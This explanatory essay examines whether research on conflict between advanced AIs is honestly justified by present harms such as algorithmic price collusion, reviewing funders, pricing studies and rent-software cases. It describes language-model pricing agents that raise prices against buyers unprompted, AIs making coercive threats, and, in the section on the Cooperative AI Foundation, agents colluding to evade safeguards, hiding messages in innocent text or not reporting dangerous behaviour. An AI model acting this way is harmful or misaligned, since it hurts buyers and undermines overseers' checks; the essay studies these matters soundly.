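# Justifying research on conflict between advanced AIs by pointing to present-day AI interaction harms

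## What research on AI bargaining studies, and the two reasons given for it

AI conflict research studies how advanced AI systems could fail to reach agreements, make threats or fight, and how to prevent this. It takes most of its concepts from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and from the branch of political science that studies why states go to war when a settlement would have left both better off. Much of the work concerns future systems and catastrophes. People who seek money or support for it can also point to harm that AI systems already cause when they interact, for instance when sellers' pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level. This may be an honest second reason for the work, but it may also be a way to win over people who would not be moved by talk of future catastrophe.

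### How bargaining fails

Bargaining fails when the parties end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than an agreement they could have made. Suppose two agents can divide 10 units between them if they agree on the division, but each has committed in advance to demanding 6. The demands add up to 12, so both agents get nothing. Both would have done better with an even split, or with a 6–4 split in either's favor.

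Agents can reach this outcome without being stupid. If one agent can show the other an irrevocable demand for 6 before the other has chosen, the other will take 4 rather than nothing, so each agent has a reason to commit first. Suppose that two uncommitted agents would split evenly, and that p is one agent's estimate of the probability that the other has already committed unseen. Committing then has an expected value of 6(1 − p), while holding back has an expected value of 5(1 − p) + 4p, so committing is better whenever p is below one in five. If both agents put the risk at one in ten, both will commit and both will get nothing.

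*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs some time to verify what the other has done, and both may lock in the demand during that delay.

Incompatible commitments of this kind are one of several causes of conflict listed in a 2021 overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research charity, of its own work. Another is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does and has an incentive to exaggerate both, so one side may fight because it mistakes a true warning for a bluff. A third is the inability to commit, where both sides would prefer an available deal to fighting but one of them cannot make a believable promise to keep it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity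 that then housed the centre, gave the example of a state that is growing stronger. That state cannot credibly promise to honour today's terms tomorrow, so its declining rival may prefer to fight now, even if both sides know all the facts and the stakes are easy to divide. Threats can also lead to conflict. If the threatener has bound itself always to follow through and the target has bound itself never to give in, the threatener does the damage and gains nothing.

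The centre also mentions two other causes of conflict: misread signals, which lead one side to punish a breach that never happened, and agents that simply want to harm others. It treats a wish to harm as a possible alignment failure, in which a system has aims its makers did not intend. The other causes could produce conflict even between systems that serve their owners faithfully, so researchers in this area think that aligning each system separately would leave part of the problem unsolved.

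Some of the research looks for remedies. One is the surrogate goal, in which designers give an AI system an extra, harmless thing to care about, such as nobody pressing a certain button, hoping that an extortionist will threaten to press the button instead of doing real damage. Caspar Oesterheld, who developed the idea with Tobias Baumann, later generalised it into the safe Pareto improvement, a change to the way agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. In the example above, the two agents might keep their demands of 6 but agree beforehand that a clash leaves each with 2 units instead of none. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the version of the centre's agenda on its website, DiGiovanni argues that such changes are unusually robust because they make conflict less damaging without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties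 to agree on what is fair.

The remedy's effect depends on how the agents respond. If a clash still guarantees 2 units, the same arithmetic makes committing attractive up to a one in three risk of a clash, compared with one in five before. A careless version of the remedy could therefore produce more clashes, though milder ones. DiGiovanni accepts that agents are not guaranteed to adopt safe Pareto improvements, and part of the centre's plan is to find out what would prevent them from doing so.

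### Why conflict matters to people who worry about s-risks

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines "significant" relative to expected future suffering, so only the very worst cases count as s-risks. Human extinction, the disaster people most often associate with advanced AI, is not necessarily an s-risk.

Conflict is different because it can involve threats. Someone who wants to extort a concession has reason to threaten whatever the target most wants to avoid. If the target cares about the welfare of others, that may be suffering inflicted on a great many of them. If bargaining fails, the threatener may carry out the threat. The centre counts these deliberate s-risks among the largest in expectation, meaning their severity weighted by their likelihood. Its ethical views give them further weight. The centre says on its *About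 us* page that happiness, even in large amounts, cannot easily outweigh extreme suffering.

People without that ethical view also have reasons to care. A war between powerful AI systems could kill everyone, or waste so many resources that civilisation achieves far less than it could have. But the 2021 overview acknowledges that the case is clearer for those who give priority to preventing suffering than for mainstream longtermists, who think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

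Some people who share these concerns do not accept the case for this research. One objection is that systems much cleverer than people will be good at striking deals, or that people with trustworthy AI assistants will be able to solve the problem later and better. The centre accepts much of this but replies that alignment may fail before such assistants exist, and that even well-aligned early systems would have to bargain over the design of their successors, which could make bad bargaining habits permanent. It also acknowledges that some very able people disagree with it about how likely catastrophic conflict is. The long-range case for the research therefore depends on judgements about future systems that nobody can yet check.

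### Who does the work and who pays for it

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the oldest of the organisations. According to its page *Transparency*, it began in July 2013 with volunteers and no expenses, and it separated from the Effective Altruism Foundation at the end of 2021. Its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to transform civilisation. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, in which each party does what is best for itself and all do worse as a result. The centre no longer studies only conflict. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, one stream of its research now deals with safe Pareto improvements and the other with the "personas" that language models take on, including malicious ones.

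A Swiss nonprofit that has had three names appears at almost every point in the funding. It started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it held around $200 million in assets, according to *Polaris Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. It is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Because of these changes, the same gift can appear under different donor names. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding commitment was $15 million in May 2021. On its early website, the foundation credited this to the Center for Emerging Risk Research, but it now credits Macroscopic.

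The more recent EA Forum entry, *Macroscopic Ventures*, lists reducing existential risks from conflict first among Macroscopic's aims, followed by the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people and the welfare of AI systems. It puts the organisation's 2025 grants at around $30 million and mentions early investments in the AI company Anthropic. Macroscopic's job advertisement *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance* gives a figure of up to $100 million for 2026. That figure is a ceiling, includes investments as well as grants, and also covers animal welfare, so the two numbers do not show that grants tripled, let alone that funding for AI conflict research did.

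The Cooperative AI Foundation is the main channel through which this money reaches universities. Its stated aim is to pay for work that gives advanced AI more "cooperative intelligence", so that everyone gains. Cooperative intelligence is roughly the set of skills that let people, machines and organisations work together. The foundation seeks improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. Its trustees include senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its first major grant, of $500,000, went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, directed by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The Center for Emerging Risk Research gave the same laboratory another $3 million. Conitzer says in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer* that the laboratory aims to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents.

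Other grants went to researchers at Oxford, Cornell, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation's published list of awards up to December 2024 includes $450,000 for a study of how language models cooperate and negotiate, and $500,000 for work on how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. The foundation mentions catastrophe only in its entry for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory.

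These organisations share people and funding. Jesse Clifton led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025, and now makes grants at Macroscopic and sits on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and others fund the centre. The foundation has also helped pay for the centre's experiments on whether certain kinds of training make AI models spiteful, according to the centre's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025).

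In June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) invited proposals on the risks of large populations of interacting AI agents, with grants of up to $1 million each. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder, and ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body. ARIA's involvement means that the case for this kind of research now has to persuade people outside the small group that first funded it.

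### The two reasons, and who hears them

The long-range reason given for AI conflict research is that it will reduce catastrophic conflict between AI systems more advanced than today's. The near-term reason points to near-term interaction harm, which is the harm AI systems already cause when they interact. Examples are algorithmic collusion, in which pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level whether or not they were instructed to, and joint tasks that AI agents do badly because they cannot coordinate.

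The near-term reason has become easier to give. In 2022 Conitzer said, in Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, that there were not yet many situations in which independent AI systems interact, and that the worry was about the future. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) still only predicted that millions of agents from different organisations would "soon" be negotiating and transacting with one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation, announcing the same call, acknowledged that a single actor still directs all the agents in most present-day cases. An appeal to what agents will soon do falls between the near-term reason and the long-range one, and a funder could easily mistake it for a report of harm already done.

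Dual justification means supporting one project with both a near-term harm and a long-range reason. A piece of research can serve two purposes, and its supporters can believe in both. The difficulty starts with the operative reason, the one that decides what someone researches or funds, whether or not anyone states it. Suppose a group chooses its topics entirely for their bearing on future catastrophe but writes its applications about present-day prices. Every sentence in the applications may be true. When does giving the near-term reason for work driven by the long-range one mislead the reader?

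The people who fund a research project and the people who carry it out may have different reasons for it. A donor may give because of s-risks, a foundation may pass the money on as funding for work on cooperation, and a university researcher may accept it out of curiosity about how language models negotiate. People who read about the results may then never learn the donor's reason, even if nobody is hiding it. Sometimes they do learn part of it. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, tells applicants for its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* that their results should be potentially relevant to the most advanced AI systems, including future ones.

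The audience also matters. A specialist funder such as Macroscopic knows the long-range reason at least as well as the applicant does, and an application that dwelt on pricing programs would be unlikely to deceive a grantmaker who used to run the Center on Long-Term Risk. Applicants to such funders are tempted instead to claim that their project bears on catastrophe when it does not.

Government funders are in a weaker position. They must account for public money, so if an application lists high prices as the harm, they will want to compare the project with other ways of lowering prices, such as stricter enforcement of competition law. A project designed for another purpose may do badly in that comparison, and an official who does not know about that purpose has no reason to look for the mismatch.

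Whether the stated reason for the research matters to academic reviewers depends on what they are reviewing. The correctness of a theorem about commitments doesn't depend on why its author wanted to prove it, but a reviewer who scores a grant proposal for its expected benefit to society is scoring the stated reason itself.

The public mostly learns about this research through announcements and news reports. From these, people may come to think of the whole field as a kind of consumer protection, and learn only later that some of its founders and funders were concerned about astronomical suffering.

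## What pricing algorithms and failing agents show about future bargaining

Algorithmic collusion is the near-term harm with the most evidence for supporters of AI conflict research to cite. Economists have simulated it and looked for it in price data, and landlords in the United States have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle claims about rent-setting software. How far this evidence supports claims about future bargaining depends on what kept the prices high.

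### From simulated sellers to petrol stations

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) prompted most of the later work. In the study, two simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. Each used Q-learning, which estimates the reward from each action in each situation by trial and error. The programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so each had 225 situations to learn about. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

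The researchers scored the result as Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is that profit under ordinary competition, when no seller could gain by changing its price alone, and πᴹ is that profit if one monopolist owned all the sellers. A score of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With two sellers, the programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across all the settings the researchers tried. In the version they examined most closely, the score was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

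To find out why neither program undercut the other, the team forced one of them to lower its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not retaliate, priced close to the competitive level. The team concluded that retaliation kept prices high, and many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained in this way.

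Germany provides evidence from a real market. Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available there in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. Because stations that buy software may differ from their neighbours in other ways, the team used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether the station itself had adopted. After adoption, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted.

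*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the team with the same main title, reports that margins rose by roughly 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station had adopted the software. Stations in those markets became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a rise. This looks like softened competition, but the researchers could not see inside the software, and Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

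### Language models as price-setters

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with two agents running on GPT-4. Each agent received a plain-language instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of the last 100 rounds, and its own notes from the previous round. The experiment tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 rounds for each. Prices ended above the competitive level under both. One version mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The other only repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's.

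Fish and her co-authors also tested whether the agents' notes affected the prices. They reset runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence from another run about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose a price again. It set substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, set to reason at length.

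Sellers in a real market would probably not all use the same model, so Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested models from four companies in markets with four sellers. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning set as low as possible. Markets made up only of Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit a monopolist could make. Gemini sellers captured 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average, although the one market with a seller of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market. Because the results varied so much by model, claims that "language models collude" should name the models tested.

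### Were the sellers colluding or making a mistake?

Critics of the early simulations first objected that the programs learned too slowly. Calvano's programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, using settings in the middle of the range tried. A shop that changed its price once an hour would need 97 years. *Artificial Collusion*, a critique of the Q-learning studies, concludes that such programs learn to collude only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's objective. It adds that, to collude, competitors must run the same algorithm with the same settings from the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule considered earns more. Firms that coordinated so closely would probably have needed an explicit cartel agreement first.

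Calvano's team acknowledged in 2020 that the timescale was an open issue, and noted that prices began to rise long before the programs settled. The language-model experiments are better evidence on this point, because their agents are already trained when they start and reach high prices within a few hundred rounds. Lee's sellers do this without sharing a model.

The realism of the simulations is harder to defend. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Fish and her co-authors found that their results survived random noise, unequal demand and rivals running different algorithms, but a simulated market with a handful of sellers is still very different from a real one. The German study examined a real market, but nobody outside the companies knows what the software does.

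A third criticism is that the high prices may come from error. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes genuine collusion, in which retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have failed to discover that undercutting pays. It shows that whether programs charge high prices can depend on how they explore. Programs without memory, which cannot punish a rival, still ended up charging high prices when they started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn. Memoryless programs that explored at random priced competitively. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting, and classes the result as spurious.

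Calvano's team maintained that their 2020 result was genuine. In October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, using 1,024 newly trained pairs of pricing algorithms. They reproduced the high prices, and also the drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But a forced price *increase* set off the same drop and recovery. In 914 of the pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

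Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable way to exploit each program's partner. The single-round price cut that Calvano's team had tested lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best available deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept their prices high because they had never tried that deviation. Calvano's team had found both sellers playing a best response in about half of their sessions, with only small losses in the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute those figures, but they do dispute the inference that a learned threat kept the sellers' prices high.

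This dispute matters much more for an argument about bargaining than it does to buyers, who pay the same high price whatever produced it. If threats deterred none of the algorithms, the Q-learning studies are not evidence that AI systems learn to threaten each other. The language-model experiments are stronger evidence because changing an agent's notes about price wars changed its prices. But Lee warns that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the computation behind its action, and treats such notes only as description.

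### Rents and the new pricing laws

The best-known legal case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department accused it of using landlords' confidential data to replace competition with coordination, and the two sides agreed to settle in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage pays no damages, admits no wrongdoing, and may train its software on non-public data only if the data are at least a year old (The MortgagePoint, *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm*, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

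IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that 41 landlords and management companies agreed to pay $359.9 million to settle a separate case brought by renters, and that a court gave final approval on 15 October 2026. Payments will depend partly on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, varying by local market. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the court has not ruled on the allegations, and the renters' claims against RealPage continue. RealPage's lawyer says the software has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Economists in the Biden administration estimated that such coordination added $70 a month to the average affected rent, according to *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* (Morgan, 2026).

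These are large sums, but the RealPage case is a poor example of near-term interaction harm. Competing landlords gave their data to one company, and its software gave them recommendations. The alleged harm did not require any AI system to act on another, so a grant proposal that cites RealPage as a case of interacting AI agents overstates the facts.

Much of the recent legislation has the same focus. US federal antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains, and several states have tried to go further. National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* says that California's law, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. The law forbids such a tool when it is part of a conspiracy or when someone coerces another party into adopting its recommendations. New York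 and Connecticut have restricted rent-setting software. Morgan counts 51 bills on algorithmic pricing in 24 states in early 2025, up from 10 in all of 2024.

The Californian ban would probably not cover two sellers whose separate programs drift towards high prices without any agreement or coercion. The laws show that legislators worry about pricing software, but they are weaker evidence that legislators have recognised a harm from interactions between independent agents.

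### Agents that fail each other

In other cases the programs' own users can end up worse off. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) calls these cases collisions, to distinguish them from collusion. In one of its examples, from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon each set the price of a biology book by a fixed rule. One charged 0.9963 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each full cycle multiplied the price by about 1.27, and within weeks the book cost more than $23 million. A more serious case is the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading helped push US share indices down by about 9%. The indices fell and almost fully recovered within 36 minutes.

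Two of the October 2026 experiments contain newer failures, though only in simulation. The GPT sellers in Lee's study captured none of the monopoly profit because their prices drifted above the level a monopolist would choose and never settled, not because they competed. Buyers went without at those prices, which hurt the sellers as well. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to stop any market from settling, so the failure also affected sellers running other models.

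Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the second failure when they separated their trained pairs and matched each program with one it had not trained with. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average fell 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. What the programs had learned worked only with their training partners. Calvano's team had seen something similar, but it let the programs keep learning, and they partly recovered.

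### What a citation of these findings may be claiming

Someone who cites these findings to support AI conflict research may mean that **the same mechanism will recur** in more advanced systems. This holds only if researchers have identified the mechanism, it persists in more capable systems, and it also operates when agents bargain over something other than prices. The Q-learning studies are weak on the first condition because the evidence that their agents learned a threat is now in serious doubt. Fish and her co-authors have stronger evidence on the first two conditions, since they ran a causal test and found similar prices with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the behavior that persisted in their experiments was two agents avoiding a fight, so research on why agents start fights needs different evidence.

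A researcher may instead cite this work to claim only that **the same methods will be useful**. Prices and wars then need to share only a structure that the methods can probe. The researcher has to name the method and explain what it would reveal about bargaining. Good candidates include inserting a false belief about a rival's intentions into an agent's notes to see whether it makes a threat, and pairing agents with strangers to see whether they can still reach agreements. However, the methods' weaknesses carry over too. The forced price cut looked for years like a test for punishment, but it turned out to give the same result when there was nothing to punish.

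Methods for controlling agents might transfer too. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies collusion between language models that choose how much to sell. According to Lee's summary, an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion, while a prohibition in the agents' instructions did not. People studying how to make AI systems keep their agreements could learn from that, although they would want an enforcer to uphold agreements between agents rather than break them up, as a competition authority would.

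A more modest claim is that present harms **prove that interaction can go wrong**, even when each system does roughly what its owner asked. The bookseller example alone is enough to prove this, but few informed critics deny it. Sceptics of AI conflict research argue that highly capable systems will be good at striking deals. Collusion, if anything, supports their argument, because programs with no means of communication, some of them very crude, reached mutually beneficial arrangements.

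Finally, the present harm may serve only as an illustration that gives readers a concrete picture of AI systems affecting one another. This use needs the least support. The example must be accurate and resemble the future problem in the respect that matters, and readers must understand that it is only an example. Algorithmic collusion is a reasonable illustration of software producing an outcome that nobody explicitly ordered, but a bad one of AI systems failing to agree.

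### Too much cooperation and too little

The table shows the size of this mismatch for one round of a four-seller market in which every seller charges the same price. It uses Lee's demand formula and the standard measure of buyers' surplus for that kind of formula. Buyers' surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. The first two prices are Lee's benchmarks, and the third is an illustrative figure for what happens when prices overshoot.

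| Price | Profit per seller | All sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 (competition) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 2.05 (monopoly) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| 2.70 (overshoot) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

When the sellers move from competition to the monopoly price, they gain 0.48 between them and buyers lose 0.66. The sellers have found an outcome that they all prefer to fighting, which is what AI conflict researchers hope future systems will do. The two agents that each demand 6 of 10 units and get nothing have failed to find such an outcome. In a market, the equivalent failure is a price war, which usually benefits buyers.

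Collusion can be called a failed bargain if buyers count as parties, which is one way to defend the comparison. If buyers paid the sellers 0.57 to return to the competitive price, each side would be about 0.09 better off. But this bargain fails because thousands of separate customers have no way to negotiate as a group, not because of incompatible commitments or threats.

The mismatch matters most for remedies. An authority that wanted to break up collusion might make sellers change their pricing programs often, so that each program kept meeting unfamiliar rivals. In the simulations of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this removed 80% of the price rise, at least until the programs had time to adapt. The same measure could do harm if agents that settle disputes depended on familiar partners to the same degree. If an agreement were worth 10 units and, purely for illustration, the scores of 0.669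 and 0.134 were the chances of reaching one, switching partners would cut the expected value of the agents' dealings from 6.7 units to 1.3.

Research that helps agents cooperate could also raise prices. Suppose researchers make agents better at recognising a shared interest and sticking to it, and a company builds this into a general-purpose model. If the improvement took DeepSeek's sellers from 24% of the available monopoly gain to Claude's 79%, each seller's profit would rise from 0.11 to 0.18 per round. Buyers would pay higher prices, even if the research applicant had promised a government funder that the work would lower them.

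Remedies for conflict do not always hurt buyers, though. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 that round instead of 0.20, a gain of 0.14. If the others respond by pricing competitively, the seller loses 0.12 each round, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make the cut unprofitable. If the sellers had adopted something like a safe Pareto improvement that guaranteed each of them 0.14 a round even in a price war, the loss would shrink to 0.06 a round, and the punishment would have to last three rounds. With only two, undercutting would be profitable and the cartel might fall apart. Buyers would gain from the lower prices that followed, but they might pay more during the price war. The effect on buyers depends on the remedy, so a project that claims both benefits should work out whether its remedy would help or hurt them.

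### Which failures come closer to bargaining

The GPT sellers that overshot the monopoly price fit the definition of a bargaining failure better than any cartel does. In the last row of the table, the sellers earn no more than they would under full competition and buyers are left with almost nothing, so everybody would prefer the monopoly price. But this failure involved little bargaining, since no seller was holding out for a larger share or carrying out a threat. A small model with minimal reasoning kept raising its prices, and a more capable one might stop.

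The programs paired with strangers are closer to conflicts that arise from misread signals. Each had learned a pattern of responses that suited its old partner, and neither could interpret the new partner's behavior. Two systems from different developers might plausibly end up in this position. The stock market crash and the runaway book price are less similar, because the programs' rules reacted to each other blindly and the programs had no joint gain to divide.

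The best parallel may be in Lee's mixed markets, in behavior that at first looks like ordinary collusion. Some seller has to keep its price high while others charge a few cents less and take more of the sales. Gemini sellers usually kept the high price, and they earned less than the Claude or DeepSeek sellers around them. Once a market had settled, they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. The arrangement survived because one side accepted a smaller share. If every seller had insisted on undercutting, the high price would have collapsed and all of them would have been worse off. The conflict is over who concedes, as it is between the two agents who both demand 6. An experimenter could make the parallel closer by letting the sellers make binding commitments in advance, or by having them negotiate a contract in words.

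This makes the research harder to justify by near-term harms. The harms that have already cost people money, such as higher rents and petrol margins, resemble bargaining failure least, while the failures that resemble it more come from simulations and have not yet harmed anyone.

### Does "long-range" still fit?

Part of the gap has closed. In 2020, programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. By early 2024, general-purpose language models did so within 300 rounds on plain-language instructions, and their notes included concerns about how a rival might retaliate. Fish and her co-authors report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Lee's experiment used the cheapest models that each AI developer offered in September 2026, with their reasoning turned down, so it probably understates the capabilities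 already available to sellers.

AI agents therefore already interact strategically. An applicant who wrote in 2020 that such agents might appear one day was being careful, but that statement is out of date in late 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's horizon of 10 to 20 years may also be too long for some of the problems it funds work on, although nobody knows how quickly agents will gain the authority to settle large disputes.

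Other parts of the long-range reason are still far from anything observed. Catastrophic conflict requires systems that control vast resources or weapons, can bind themselves to a threat, and can convince an opponent that they are bound. A pricing agent that lowers a price is not committed to it, because it can raise the price again next round. The most it can usually do to a rival is take away some profit, and its owner can switch it off. These limits depend largely on what people allow the systems to do, so better models do not automatically remove them.

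"Long-range" therefore conflates how distant a harm is with how much its severity differs from that of present harms, though the two used to coincide. If progress continues at its recent pace, the harm could come soon and still be far worse than an overpriced flat. An applicant could avoid the confusion by dropping the word and stating how severe a conflict the work is meant to prevent and what capabilities the systems would need before it could happen. A reader could then see that a project on catastrophic threats may be urgent in 2026 even if it never reduces rents.

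## What researchers and funders say their reasons are

These organisations stop mentioning s-risks as their audience widens, but they mostly replace them with other claims about future AI. If dual justification misleads people in practice, researchers who worry about s-risks would be expected to name them when writing for each other and to talk about present-day harms, such as high prices, when writing for everyone else. The published work fits only the first half of that pattern.

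### The Center on Long-Term Risk

The centre's agenda on cooperation and conflict began to appear online in December 2019. It was written mainly for people working on AI safety and strategy, and secondarily for academics in related fields. The preface opens by giving s-risks as the motive and adds that the questions matter on a range of ethical views and forecasts about AI. Jesse Clifton, the main author, said at the time that he had looked for topics that were especially important for reducing s-risks but that people with other priorities could also value. By his own account, then, he chose the topics partly because of concern about s-risks.

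*Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, published the same month, gives donors the same reason for the work, namely s-risks. It advises people to donate elsewhere if they find suffering-focused ethics implausible, think s-risks very unlikely and do not consider the work neglected. It gives the same advice to anyone who does not trust the foundation's priorities, for example because they see almost no chance of transformative AI within 20 years. This advice suggests that the foundation was not trying to win over people who did not share its concerns.

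The agenda gives two reasons, both about advanced AI. It treats present-day systems as something to experiment on. For example, one part covers how researchers could use today's learning methods to reduce failures of cooperation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote its 2021 overview for the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. It opens by claiming that making powerful systems more cooperative is valuable to everyone who wants to shape the long-run future. Someone who read only the opening would think the case was more broadly persuasive, but the Center says plainly, many paragraphs later, that the case is clearer for people focused on suffering.

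The overview mentions no near-term harm, although it describes experiments on existing AI. One used a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players prefer different concerts but would both rather go together than alone. The centre trained agents with LOLA, a method in which each agent accounts for how the other learns. When the centre paired agents from separate training runs, much as systems from different developers might meet, they often reached a result that was worse for both than another they could have reached. They did not have this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate. The centre uses the result to argue that researchers should test agents with unfamiliar partners, and does not suggest that such agents have hurt anyone.

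The centre also doubts that the learning algorithm in one of its working papers has much practical use, and values the paper partly for the experience its two authors gained. It says it hopes to draw more people into the field, which gives it a reason to make its case to as many people as possible. In these documents it does so by pointing to other long-range harms, such as extinction, rather than present ones.

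### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation writes for a wider audience, including university researchers who may never have heard of s-risks. Its mission page does not mention s-risks, nor does it cite a present harm as the reason for the work. The foundation prioritises long-term improvements that would probably not happen without its support. Its definition of advanced AI covers today's best systems, the powerful ones it expects within its 10-to-20-year horizon, and the people and organisations around them.

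The mission page comes closest to AI conflict research when it discusses how the foundation's grants could do harm. An agent that is good at committing to agreements may also be good at committing to coercive threats, and an agent that understands others well can deceive them. The foundation therefore wants research that advances the helpful skills faster than the harmful ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk has the same central worry, but connects it to astronomical suffering, which the mission page does not.

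The page names Macroscopic Ventures as the foundation's backer but does not explain why Macroscopic gave the money. An applicant could find the reasons elsewhere in a few minutes. An applicant who didn't look would correctly conclude that the foundation exists to make future AI more cooperative, but would miss one of the donor's reasons for funding it.

In *Collusion*, its call for research on the subject, the Cooperative AI Foundation says it is worried that AI agents could work together to get round safeguards or laws. The call gives no pricing example, although algorithmic collusion is the best-documented near-term harm. The foundation would like to fund ways of detecting collusion, including collusion through messages that agents hide inside innocent-looking text. It would also like to fund ways of preventing collusion, general theories of what makes it easier, and an ambitious benchmark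 for measuring it.

The word "collusion" can confuse people because economists use it for coordination that keeps prices high, while in AI safety it often means that one system helps another get past a check, for instance by not reporting dangerous behaviour it was supposed to report. A grant for "research on AI collusion" could be for either, and a government official who had read about collusion over rents and petrol prices would probably assume it was about pricing even if it was about safety.

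The Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants that it will be hard to learn anything about advanced AI from work in this area. It asks for research on phenomena likely to matter to society in the long term, with results that should generalise to large, complex systems of advanced agents. It is unlikely to fund a project that only shows a correlation between some condition and collusion in one setting.

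Much of the pricing research would be hard to justify by that standard. Lee's comparison of Claude and GPT sellers could be useful to a competition authority, but it covers only cheap models in one simulated market. Fish and her co-authors have a stronger case because they ran a causal test, but they would still have to argue that the behaviour extends beyond pricing.

These rules give applicants a motive to cite long-range risks they don't believe in to fund work on near-term harms, which is the reverse of the usual charge. Suppose an economist wants to know whether hotels' pricing agents overcharge guests. The project may be well worth doing for the guests' sake, but to win this grant the economist must connect it to advanced AI, perhaps with a paragraph on how the same behaviour could help future systems escape human oversight. If the economist doesn't believe that paragraph, the real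 reason for the project is the near-term harm, and the paragraph is there to get the money. The foundation's reviewers know the subject and may notice. The call doesn't show how many applicants do this.

### Real-world examples in the 2025 report on multi-agent risks

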